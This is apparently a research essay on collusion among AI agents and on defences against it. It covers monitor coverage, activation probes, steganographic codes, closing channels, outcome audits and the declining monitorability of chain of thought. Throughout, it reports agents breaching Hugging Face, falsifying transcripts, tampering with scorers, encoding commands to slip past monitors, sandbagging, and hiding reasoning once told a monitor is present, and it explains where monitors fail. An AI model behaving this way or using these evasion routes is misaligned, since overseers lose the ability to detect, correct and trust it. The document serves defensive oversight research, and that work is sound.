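Developers cannot read most of this material themselves, so they use models to read it first. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A monitor reviews transcripts after the agents have acted and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about such monitoring.

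Before the July incident, OpenAI said that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitoring covered the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and humans received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups. The misbehaviour the company found included agents encoding commands in Base64 to get around monitors.

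OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, such as the evaluation whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The 99.9% coverage figure for internal coding therefore did not measure how much was monitored in research workloads, where the collusion happened. GovAI recommends that companies report, for each type of deployment, the share of output they monitor, which would let outsiders see such a gap.

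Since the incident, OpenAI has extended monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security. The company doesn't include messages between agents in this list, though it does name unauthorised coordination in a separate framework it is developing for escalating incidents. A monitor that looks for harmful acts might miss agents that are only exchanging notes.

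OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and in June responders who had found an earlier message board let the evaluation continue.

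The probability d is harder to establish than coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how many reach a human, since later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

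The missing steps can greatly reduce the share of attacks caught. In an invented example, a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep half of those, and human reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. The system catches 36% of attacks, but the company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. GovAI wants companies to publish the rate at each step and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also warns that these rates are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. A test set without hidden codes can't be used to estimate d for agents that use them.

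### Alerts and the people who follow them up

Even when a monitor reads everything, people still have to read its alerts. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to carry out a secret side task while appearing to work on its main one. A monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task, and estimated the probability that the run should be flagged. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

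That is a reasonable rate for an experiment, but at a large company it would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain collusion, and that the monitor flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest. It raises about 508 alerts, of which eight are real. If reviewers have time to check 50 alerts at random and always recognise a real one, they have about a 56% chance of catching at least one colluding transcript.

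The monitor still helps a lot, since the same reviewers would have only a 5% chance of finding a colluding transcript if they opened 50 at random without it. But the 56% is far below the near certainty that the formula gives for f = 1 and d = 0.8. The developer is now limited by how many alerts it can follow up, so a monitor with fewer false alarms would help more than one that detected slightly more attacks.

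OpenAI says its follow-up system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company doesn't give the number of alerts or reviewers in this description. Because a false alarm can stop an experiment, the rule creates pressure to raise the threshold for paging, which would cause more real cases to be missed.

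### What one close reading cost

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues gives a rare measure of the time and money needed to understand collusion after the fact. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth, and used about $400,000 of model credits to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The transcripts therefore took at most about $300 of credits each.

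Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

At the same price per transcript, closely reading 30,000 runs would cost about $9 million, and reading a 1% sample would cost about $90,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, but the exact number is not public. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because it only has to flag transcripts that deserve a closer look, not reconstruct a week of events.

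Expert time is harder to buy than model credits. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigating each on the scale of the July inquiry would take 264 days on site and about $18 million in credits. Most would need less, since the July attack was exceptionally large. But the July inquiry was limited in scope, and METR expects that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

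### Whether cheap monitors will end the reading problem

One could object that the shortage of reading is temporary. A model uses about as much compute to read a token as to write one, so a single pass by a monitor of the same size should take no more compute than the run, and a smaller monitor would take less. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. On their last visit, Wijk and colleagues could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass over all their transcripts would have taken about 16 minutes if the transcripts averaged five million tokens each. On this view, f will soon be close to 1 wherever a developer keeps records.

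This is a good argument about f, and OpenAI's figure for coding agents supports it, but it doesn't settle how well the monitors detect problems in what they read. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that detection accuracy in its tests depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, so a developer that uses a small monitor to save money can't assume it will catch a stronger agent. Reading a model's reasoning can also be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), so cheap monitoring of messages alone gives up much of the benefit.

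The July inquiry also shows that a strong model can fail as a reader even when it doesn't have to decode a hidden message. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that analysed the transcripts left out a large amount of data while making a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The search that found 96 transcripts with falsified commands missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the main board. The investigators think the search missed these mostly because the falsification happened in complicated background processes that Sol had trouble following.

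The results also depended on how the investigators posed the question. Sol found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. A monitor's d therefore depends partly on its instructions, so a developer that measures it with one set of instructions can't rely on the figure for another.

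Sol did better on narrow tasks with checkable answers. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had Sol search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and probably the right agent in another six. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but they also say the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without Sol.

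Monitors can produce more analysis than people have time to use. Sol's agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had little time to use the results from three of their twelve searches of the full transcript set. Two of those three searches covered joint projects and team structures, the topics closest to collusion. Colluding agents could add to this overload by producing large amounts of suspicious but harmless text, though the investigators don't report that any agent did this on purpose.

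Agents can also try to mislead the monitor. OpenAI found that some agents had printed text intended to fool the automated evaluator. Nothing suggests that this worked, but a monitor may have to read text written to influence it.

Finally, the monitor may have the same tendencies as the agents it reads. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading so much about collusion might make the analysis agents more likely to collude. One analysis agent described how an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but did not plainly call this deceptive. A second thought the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

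Sol may have made that judgement because it adopted the point of view of the text it was reading, not out of loyalty to the attackers, and a model from another company might do the same. The effect for a developer is similar either way. The monitor understands the message but doesn't treat it as misconduct, so d can be low even when the agents write in plain English.

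## Which defences work against which route

Besides reading messages, a developer can defend against colluding agents by looking inside the models, rewording what agents send, closing off the places where they write, checking the results of their work, relying on other agents to report collusion, or using different models for jobs that check one another. Each defence works against some routes but not others.

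### Probes on the models' internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, from those numbers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for whether probes can detect a colluding group.

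Rose and colleagues trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In one, four agents decide which of two patients gets a donated liver. Two have secret instructions to favour the patient a hospital benefactor prefers, and a private channel where they can plan before the public discussion. For training, the researchers kept only the 36 collusive runs in which the pair had visibly coordinated and both voted as instructed.

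A probe gives each agent a score

s = z · d,

where z is the agent's activations and d is the set of weights that best separates colluders from honest agents in the training runs. The researchers then need a rule that turns four scores into one verdict. They compared five, of which two are simple. One takes the highest score. The other takes the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two. If the agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the rules give 2.1 and 1.8. If an alarming topic raised every score by 1, the highest score would rise to 3.1 and could cause a false alarm, while the difference would stay at 1.8. But the difference rule assumes exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength.

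They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two new kinds of task. The first was office work of six types, such as slipping flawed code past reviewers, promoting a stock or slanting a news story. The second was blackjack. Four agents played games of eight hands, and in half of the games two of them formed a card-counting team. Each of the 20 teams was instructed to cooperate secretly and invented its own code in a private channel before play. In each hand, one partner learned whether the remaining cards favoured the players and signalled this through casual table talk, and the other adjusted its bets.

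The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five rules. Each score is the chance that a rule ranks a collusive run as more suspicious than an honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model playing the agents | Committees | Office tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
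| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best rule for each model was nearly perfect on blackjack, but it differed between models, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. Office tasks were harder. On Llama, the best rule caught only 38% of collusive office runs with false alarms limited to 1%. A different rule caught every collusive blackjack game under the same limit, but with only 20 honest games for comparison, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Scores on office tasks also fell in larger groups, to between 0.45 and 0.64 with two colluders among eight Qwen agents, though blackjack scores stayed near 1.

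### How text monitors did on the same games

Rose and colleagues also had models read the table talk and judge whether anything suspicious was going on. The result depended on the model and on what it knew beforehand:

| Monitor | Collusive games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
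| Qwen3-32B, also shown card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also shown card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown committee examples | 11 | 0 |

With general instructions, both monitors failed, as Qwen flagged almost nothing and Claude flagged everything. Claude separated the games perfectly once it had seen examples, even though the examples used different codes from those in the test. The codes were therefore nothing like the perfectly secure schemes in the theory. They changed the kind of remark a player made, which a strong monitor could notice if it knew what to look for. A developer will seldom have examples of collusion it has yet to discover, so the fairest comparison with the probes is the last row, where Claude learned from committee runs, as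 the probes had, and caught 55% of the teams.

The text monitors also couldn't see the private channel, where the blackjack partners had agreed on their code in ordinary language. A developer that recorded and read that channel would have known the code before the first hand, so the teams depended on the channel being unmonitored as well as on steganography.

### Detecting a decision or an instruction

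Each colluder's prompt told it that it was secretly part of a team, and its activations reflected that prompt. This gave the probes an advantage over the text monitors that has little to do with codes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested how much this matters. They reused the NARCBench committees and added agents that received the same instruction to collude and a note that they had decided to refuse. The published type of probe scored 0.46 and could not tell these refusers from colluders.

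Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe that included the refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context. The probe had mostly been detecting that an agent was told to collude, though removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the drop.

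To isolate the decision, they gave agents one identical prompt and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 on colluders and refusers without the instruction, so some trace of the decision is there. It is too faint for a reliable alarm. The next table shows the share of collusion attempts that each method caught before the committee voted, at 1% false alarms:

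| Method | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier that knows which option each agent argued for in public | 5% |
| Published type of probe | 6% |
| Text classifiers and models reading the discussion | 10–25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The 5% is an upper limit only for detectors that rely on the agents' positions. Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit on what anyone could learn from the public discussion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option before the vote. But ordinary text classifiers exceed it, presumably by picking up tone or phrasing.

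A probe that detects instructions is of little use if the developer can read the prompt. It becomes useful when the goal comes from another source, such as training or text that an outsider has slipped into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman tested the first of these by training a collusive goal into a model's weights and giving every agent an honest prompt. The 86% probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The model was trained on colluders' replies from the same kind of committee, so the probes may have responded to some other trace of those replies and not to the goal.

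Collusion that nobody instructs matters most, and the evidence on it is weak. In Shi and co-authors' test, two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault stops them from sending enough text to check it properly. Rose and colleagues counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, though some of these approvals may have been bad judgement rather than collusion. Their five rules scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and an agent stated the collusion openly in its justification or reflection in only two of the 229 rounds. On Shi and co-authors' own episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two studies used different episodes, which may explain why one found much more open discussion than the other.

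Probes need little compute, and Rose and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary processors, but they require access to the activations of every agent under suspicion. A company that runs its own agents has this access, as does anyone who uses open models, but a customer who rents a model usually doesn't. If two companies' agents collude, neither company can probe both. Thresholds also need resetting for each new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. The developer can reset the threshold using only honest traffic from the new task, without examples of collusion.

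### Finding hidden data in a fine-tuned model

Some probes look for the hidden message itself. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned (trained further) to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt through the wording of their replies. The secret passes from one model to an outsider rather than between two colluding agents, but an agent that passes on a password in code has a similar task.

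Westphal and colleagues argue that comparing such a model's text with ordinary text will not settle whether it is hiding messages, because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes. They calculate that a model could hide ten bits in each token with little change to its word probabilities. This example favours the attacker because it assumes that the token needed to carry the message is always the model's first or second choice, which would seldom be true with 1,024 possible messages per token.

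Their own method compares the suspect model with the original. They had the models write 1,000 replies to prompts containing known secrets, then trained probes to predict the secret from the activations. When the tester knew how the text encoded the bits, probes on the final layer predicted 95% to 100% of the bits correctly in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the originals. When the tester didn't know the encoding, a different probe could still approximate the secret, and did so better in most fine-tuned models than in the originals. The signal was still detectable when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instruction-following, as it might be in a model meant for deployment.

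The tester needs the suspect model's activations, a clean copy of the original, and secrets to plant. The detection tests used models with 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to leak. The tests don't show whether a probe would find a code that two agents worked out during a task, without any change to their weights.

### Rewording messages and closing channels

Dineen and colleagues found that rewording works better against an existing code than against one that forms while the rewording is in place. Rewording requires an extra model call for every message, and the rewriter can introduce factual errors. It also reaches only the channels that the developer runs, so it would not have affected the July 2026 message board. Nor does it stop coordination in plain English, because a faithful rewrite preserves the plan.

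Closing a channel stops both hidden and plain messages. When Dineen and colleagues replaced one agent's messages with a fixed reply, its partner did no better than chance. But the agents can then no longer work together through that channel, so closing it makes most sense for agents that are supposed to work alone. The developer also has to know every place where agents can leave something for others to find. OpenAI erased its agents' messages when it replaced the software store in July, but the agents still had a shared store and the same reasons to use it, and new messages appeared about a day after evaluations resumed.

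Isolation has no effect on coordination that doesn't need messages. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied had no channel except the market, which a developer can't close without ending the task.

### Auditing outcomes

An auditor can examine what agents do rather than what they write. In the blackjack games, for example, if a team's code works, the betting partner stakes more when the cards are favourable. Rose and colleagues measured the correlation between each player's bets and the count, a running tally of how favourable the cards are. The correlation averaged +0.42 for the betting partners and was close to zero for everybody else. It exceeded +0.5 in 11 of the 20 collusive games.

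But eight hands are too few for a reliable alarm. The correlation for an honest player's bets would exceed +0.5 by chance roughly one time in ten, so a rule that flagged every player above that level would wrongly flag someone in about a third of honest four-player games. Over 50 hands, chance would produce a correlation of +0.42 or more for only about one honest player in a thousand. An outcome audit can therefore work well when agents repeat similar decisions many times, even if nobody breaks the code. It would also flag an honest player who counted cards alone, so an alert still needs investigation.

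An auditor can also detect collusion from the votes afterwards, which is easy when the right answer is known and honest agents seldom get it wrong. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest runs with a score of 0.990. They present this as a flaw in earlier evaluations, since success meant voting for that option, and a monitor that waits for the vote cannot prevent the collusion. In code review, where honest reviewers also approved flawed changes, the same rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

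Most of the work in an outcome audit is establishing what honest agents would have done. Economists can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market, but in a real one, high prices may come from high costs rather than collusion. An audit can also miss collusion if it measures only the team's overall result. Nakamura and colleagues found that a coalition could benefit at its teammates' expense while that result looked normal, and that comparing results agent by agent exposed the gain.

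Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap applies the same idea to a single message. It compares the message's effect on the recipient with its effect on a trusted outsider, so it can work before any harm is done.

### Other agents as a check

Honest agents can catch colluders' work without knowing that anyone colluded. Rose and colleagues report that in the office tasks, honest reviewers almost always spotted the security flaw that a colluding pair had planted in a code change. When flawed code had to pass through a tester, a reviewer and a deployer, the honest agents stopped it about two thirds of the time. When they failed, the reviewer had trusted the colluding tester's results and the deployer had trusted the reviewer.

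Checks were weaker when the flaw was in emphasis. Agents writing a shared knowledge base concentrated on their own entries and usually let a biased entry through. Honest stock analysts often repeated the case for the stock the colluders had chosen. This suggests that each checker should be given the original material, not the previous agent's summary, and asked specifically to examine it.

For reporting to work, an agent that notices misconduct also has to tell somebody. Some of DeepMind's agents reported the cheating to an address that nobody monitored, and none of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts investigators studied alerted a human. A reporting channel is easy to set up, but staff have to read the reports and filter out the false ones.

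### Different models for different roles

Suppose each model has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to approve a partner's flawed work, and the developer can't tell which models are willing. If a coding agent and its reviewer run on the same model, the chance that both are willing is 10%. If they run on two models whose dispositions are independent, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If each model independently has a 10% chance of being willing to collude, a developer that uses three models has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance that at least one is willing, and copies of that model could still collude with one another. Using different models for agents and for the agents that check them helps, but mixing models at random across a workforce may not. The models' dispositions may also be far from independent, because companies train models on similar data and sometimes on one another's output.

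The experiments support a modest benefit from mixing different models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family pick matching options more often than mixed groups do. In Zeng and Rudzicz's game, GPT-4.1 kept choosing another company's model as its partner, and that model refused, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's attempts to collude failed. Differences in ability alone did little in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, where larger and smaller sellers kept prices almost as high as two matched ones. Different models can also sometimes read each other's codes. GPT-6 Astra recovered messages from Claude Fable's pictures about as well as Fable did.

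Running several models means testing and maintaining each one, and a weaker second model will miss more of the first model's mistakes.

### Defences and routes side by side

A dash marks a combination that none of the studies discussed here tested. "None" means the defence cannot work against that route because of how it operates.

| Defence | Hidden code | Plain text that nobody reads | Unsanctioned channel | Tacit coordination |
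|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by a monitor | Rose and colleagues: from 1 to 20 of 20 games, depending on the monitor | OpenAI: its current system would have raised an alert a day before the July breach | None, unless the developer records the channel | Lee and Park: some models' reasoning reveals it |
| Rewording | Dineen and colleagues: strong against an existing code, weaker if present from the start | None | None | None |
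| Activation probes | Rose and colleagues: up to 0.99–1.00 on blackjack, with instructed agents | Mohsin and Rahman: at chance on openly discussed collusion | Mohsin and Rahman: 45–86% of attempts planned in private, with instructed agents | – |
| Closing channels | Dineen and colleagues: partner falls to chance | – | OpenAI: agents soon found another place to write | Fish and colleagues: prices stayed high with no channel |
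| Outcome audits | Rose and colleagues: bets followed the count clearly in 11 of 20 games | – | Mohsin and Rahman: nearly perfect on committee votes, 15% in code review | Lee and Park: profits show it if the competitive level is known |
| Checks and reports by other agents | – | DeepMind: 24% objected, audited or reported | Rose and colleagues: reviewers caught most planted code flaws | – |
| Different models | Dineen and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol learned Claude Sonnet 5's code, but not the reverse | Zeng and Rudzicz: an unwilling partner blocked most alliances | – | Keppo and colleagues: almost no effect from model size |

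Rewording is the most specialised defence because it works only against hidden codes. Closing channels works against any kind of message, but developers can close only the channels they know about. Outcome audits apply most widely because they don't depend on how the agents communicated, which makes the table's gap under plain text less worrying than it looks. They are also the only defence in the table that can expose tacit coordination when the agents' reasoning shows no sign of it.

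Audits of outcomes can come too late. An audit of bets or prices can work because the harm builds up over many small decisions, and the developer can step in after the first few. But a stolen password may produce no visible outcome until somebody uses it, and by then the damage may be done. Stopping that kind of collusion requires a defence that acts before the message takes effect, such as a closed channel, a monitor or a probe. If the sender and receiver belong to different companies, probing both would require the companies to share access to their models' activations or to run the same probe and exchange the scores.

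## Capability thresholds and the division of research effort

The research effort that steganography deserves depends on what models can do with hidden messages and how far overseers have dealt with easier ways to coordinate undetected. Researchers can measure both. The thresholds in the table below are judgement calls, chosen so that agents above them could do serious harm during ordinary work.

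| Ability | Level that would raise the priority | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a code with no private channel and no feedback | Two agents that have never met pass on one of 16 unordered secrets at least half the time | Many fresh pairs, one round each, with a monitor reading |
| Hide enough for a complex plan | 1,000 bits in 100 ordinary messages | Random strings, which the receiver cannot guess |
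| Reason while hiding the reasoning | The model solves more problems unnoticed than it solves with no written reasoning | Problems that need at least 1,000 tokens of working, before and after training |
| Survive rewriting | The code keeps half its capacity when rewriting starts with the first message | Dozens of games, counting only rewrites that preserve the facts |
| Deceive an equally capable monitor | A copy of the receiver with the full history misses most coded exchanges at 1% false alarms | The monitor gets every message, choice and outcome |

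### Where the models of 2026 stand

**Agreeing on a code.** GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the first level in one case, when it read 59% of another copy's weather descriptions correctly before any feedback. That case was favourable because weather has a natural order, which network connections lack, and no monitor was reading the messages. Even a shared preference may not be enough. Dineen and colleagues found that senders and receivers agreed completely on compass directions when asked separately, yet the receivers' accuracy was well short of perfect when play began.

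In one of the security games, however, Claude Opus 5, playing the investigator, came to signal through the first letters of adjectives, and a Sol receiver with no history still identified 13 of 16 connections. Opus had 60 rounds of feedback to arrive at this code, so the game doesn't show that two models with no history would start with it. Dineen and colleagues also cite work by Rippin and co-authors (2026) in which models prompted independently chose similar steganographic schemes.

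A developer can look for a code before the receiver has learned to read it. Dineen and colleagues define V as the best accuracy that an ideal receiver could reach if it knew exactly how the sender words each secret:

V = (1/K) · Σ max q(m | s), summed over all messages m, taking the largest value over the secrets s.

Here K is the number of equally likely secrets, and q(m | s) is the chance that the sender writes m when the secret is s. Suppose a sender with four secrets always writes one sentence for the first, another for the second, and a third for both of the others. Then V = (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, although a receiver that is still guessing scores only 0.25. In the simpler of the two games, a mapping fitted to the final messages decoded round-four messages more accurately than the receiver did at the time.

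A developer can estimate V by rerunning the sender many times on each secret. But in free writing nearly every sentence is new, so a naive count would give a value close to 1 even for an honest agent. The auditor therefore has to fit the mapping on some messages and score it on others.

**Carrying a plan.** The second level is 10 bits per message. The security game could measure at most 2 bits because it had only four secrets. Karpov's counting test allowed longer messages, and scores rose gradually between model generations. Averaged over all lengths, the share of numbers encoded correctly was 43% for Claude Opus 4, 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. At 16 digits, Opus 4.5 got no sequences entirely right and xAI's Grok Code Fast got 4%. The GPT-5 models scored lower than the older GPT-4.1 but also refused more often, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean they are less capable.

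A picture can hide more information than a sentence. Arab48 reports that 23 of Claude Fable's 50 pictures were night scenes in which each building's height stood for a letter and the gaps between groups of buildings separated the words. One picture carried a whole phrase, so a short plan would fit into a few pictures. Agents that routinely exchange images may already be past the second level if the receiver knows to look and the overseer does not check.

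The newest evidence on reasoning in code comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra and Sol a programming task together with a maths problem to solve in secret, and told them to hide the answer in their code. OpenAI chose maths problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol almost never solved some problems that it usually solved when given them alone. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions caught it every time.

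This agrees with Karpov's finding for earlier models. But both tests relied on instructions alone, and Schulz and colleagues' packing puzzle shows that training can produce hidden calculation in at least one kind of task. Repeating OpenAI's test on a model trained to solve the problems and avoid detection would come much closer to settling the question.

The fourth level, surviving rewriting, has nominally been reached already. Codes that formed under paraphrasing kept more than half their capacity, but that estimate is based on only three games and includes many factually inaccurate updates. A stricter paraphraser might remove more of that capacity.

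Dineen and colleagues gave their monitor no history, so the fifth test is still unresolved for codes that agents work out themselves. The Opus game suggests that the monitor's main problem was not a lack of ability. Sol was both the monitor and the receiver, so one copy approved updates that another copy, which had never met the sender, could mostly read. The approving copy may have lacked the list of connections that gave the initials their meaning. A developer could easily have supplied that list.

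### What overseers would have to achieve first

Hidden codes protect a small group of agents most when somebody reads everything, so the first threshold for overseers is coverage. A sensible level would be 99% of transcripts in every category of work, not just on average. OpenAI claims to exceed this level for one model, saying that its monitors cover all of Astra's tool-using work, both for customers and inside the company.

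A company whose monitors read everything must still decide how to respond to what they find. OpenAI's production monitoring system assigns each finding a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and stay hidden, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest priority. A stricter monitor, built for the test and given the full record, caught almost all of the sabotage. The gap is partly due to how many alerts a company is willing to treat as emergencies.

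A second threshold is closing unsanctioned channels. The natural measure is how often agents find a usable channel without being pointed to it. Tom's Hardware describes tests in October 2026 in which OpenAI asked teams of agents to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate across the barriers separating them. The tests turned up three channels besides the processor channel. Most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit, even though OpenAI usually gave the agents help. Developers may therefore be able to close high-capacity channels, such as shared stores, well before low-capacity ones.

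Coordination also requires agents to be inclined to seek a way to communicate. On tasks like those of July, OpenAI found that Sol speculated about other agents and about contacting them in 43% of a sample of its runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. In another test, agents came across a simulated message board full of improper requests. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

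If agents don't seek each other out, every route is less urgent, including the hidden ones. But the fall from 43% to 4% was measured by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning, so some of the fall may only reflect what it left unwritten. OpenAI also notes that none of these tests measured contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding system, although it had noticed such contact internally.

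### The loss of readable reasoning

An agent that devises a code has to choose a scheme, assign meanings to signals and check that the cover text reads naturally. If it does this work in its chain of thought, a monitor can catch it there, however well the agent hides the finished message. A third threshold on the overseer's side is therefore the point at which chain of thought stops revealing this work.

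OpenAI acknowledged movement in that direction in the *Safety overview* (2026) that it published with Astra on September 3. It wrote that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that a monitor can tell less about what the model is doing. The fuller system card gives the figures, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models:

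| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about how to word its reasoning, OpenAI (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Monitor of reasoning catches deliberate wrong answers, after an instruction to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

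GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 1.7% on the first measure. In one example, Astra described a quiet room and a sunlit desk in its chain of thought, as instructed, while correctly answering a history question it could probably have answered from memory. Control over the chain of thought weakens as the reasoning gets longer. AISI also cautions that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure.

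A further experiment tested whether Astra would conceal its reasoning without being told to. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy service. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack at first, but substantially fewer after OpenAI added a sentence telling Astra that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

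That last result is less reassuring for hidden codes, because a coded message looks innocent in a way that an attack on a server does not. Without readable reasoning, a monitor has little evidence beyond the message itself until the receiver acts. Deliberate failure on a test is a closer parallel, because a wrong answer also looks innocent. When Astra and Sol gave wrong answers on purpose in a multiple-choice test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged almost none of them, even though it read the full record.

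Two of OpenAI's findings suggest otherwise. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so difficult planning should still be visible. And when OpenAI had the models leak confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch from its output than Sol, the older model. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used first letters, image metadata and captions.

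It is unknown whether devising a code counts as difficult planning. A model that solves half-hour maths problems without writing anything might also devise a simple code that way. Researchers could test this directly in Dineen and colleagues' security game by recording the senders' chain of thought and counting how many of the successful senders mention the code.

OpenAI has not established why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. The increase built up during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly did not cause it, and confident that the model's architecture did not either. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), outside experts had a separate worry about this technique, which was that other companies would copy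 and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

### What developers, funders and researchers have proposed

In 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues signed a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, as Gizmodo recalled after Astra's release. OpenAI's plans of September 2026 follow from that concern. The company wants to learn whether it can reverse Astra's control over its own reasoning, and to test defences against misconduct that needs no written reasoning. It is also looking into alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, such as reading activations, and into training that keeps reasoning readable without teaching models to conceal it.

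OpenAI adds that it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also developing tests for unintended contact between agents. None of these projects explicitly addresses steganography, although probes on activations might detect a code that readers miss.

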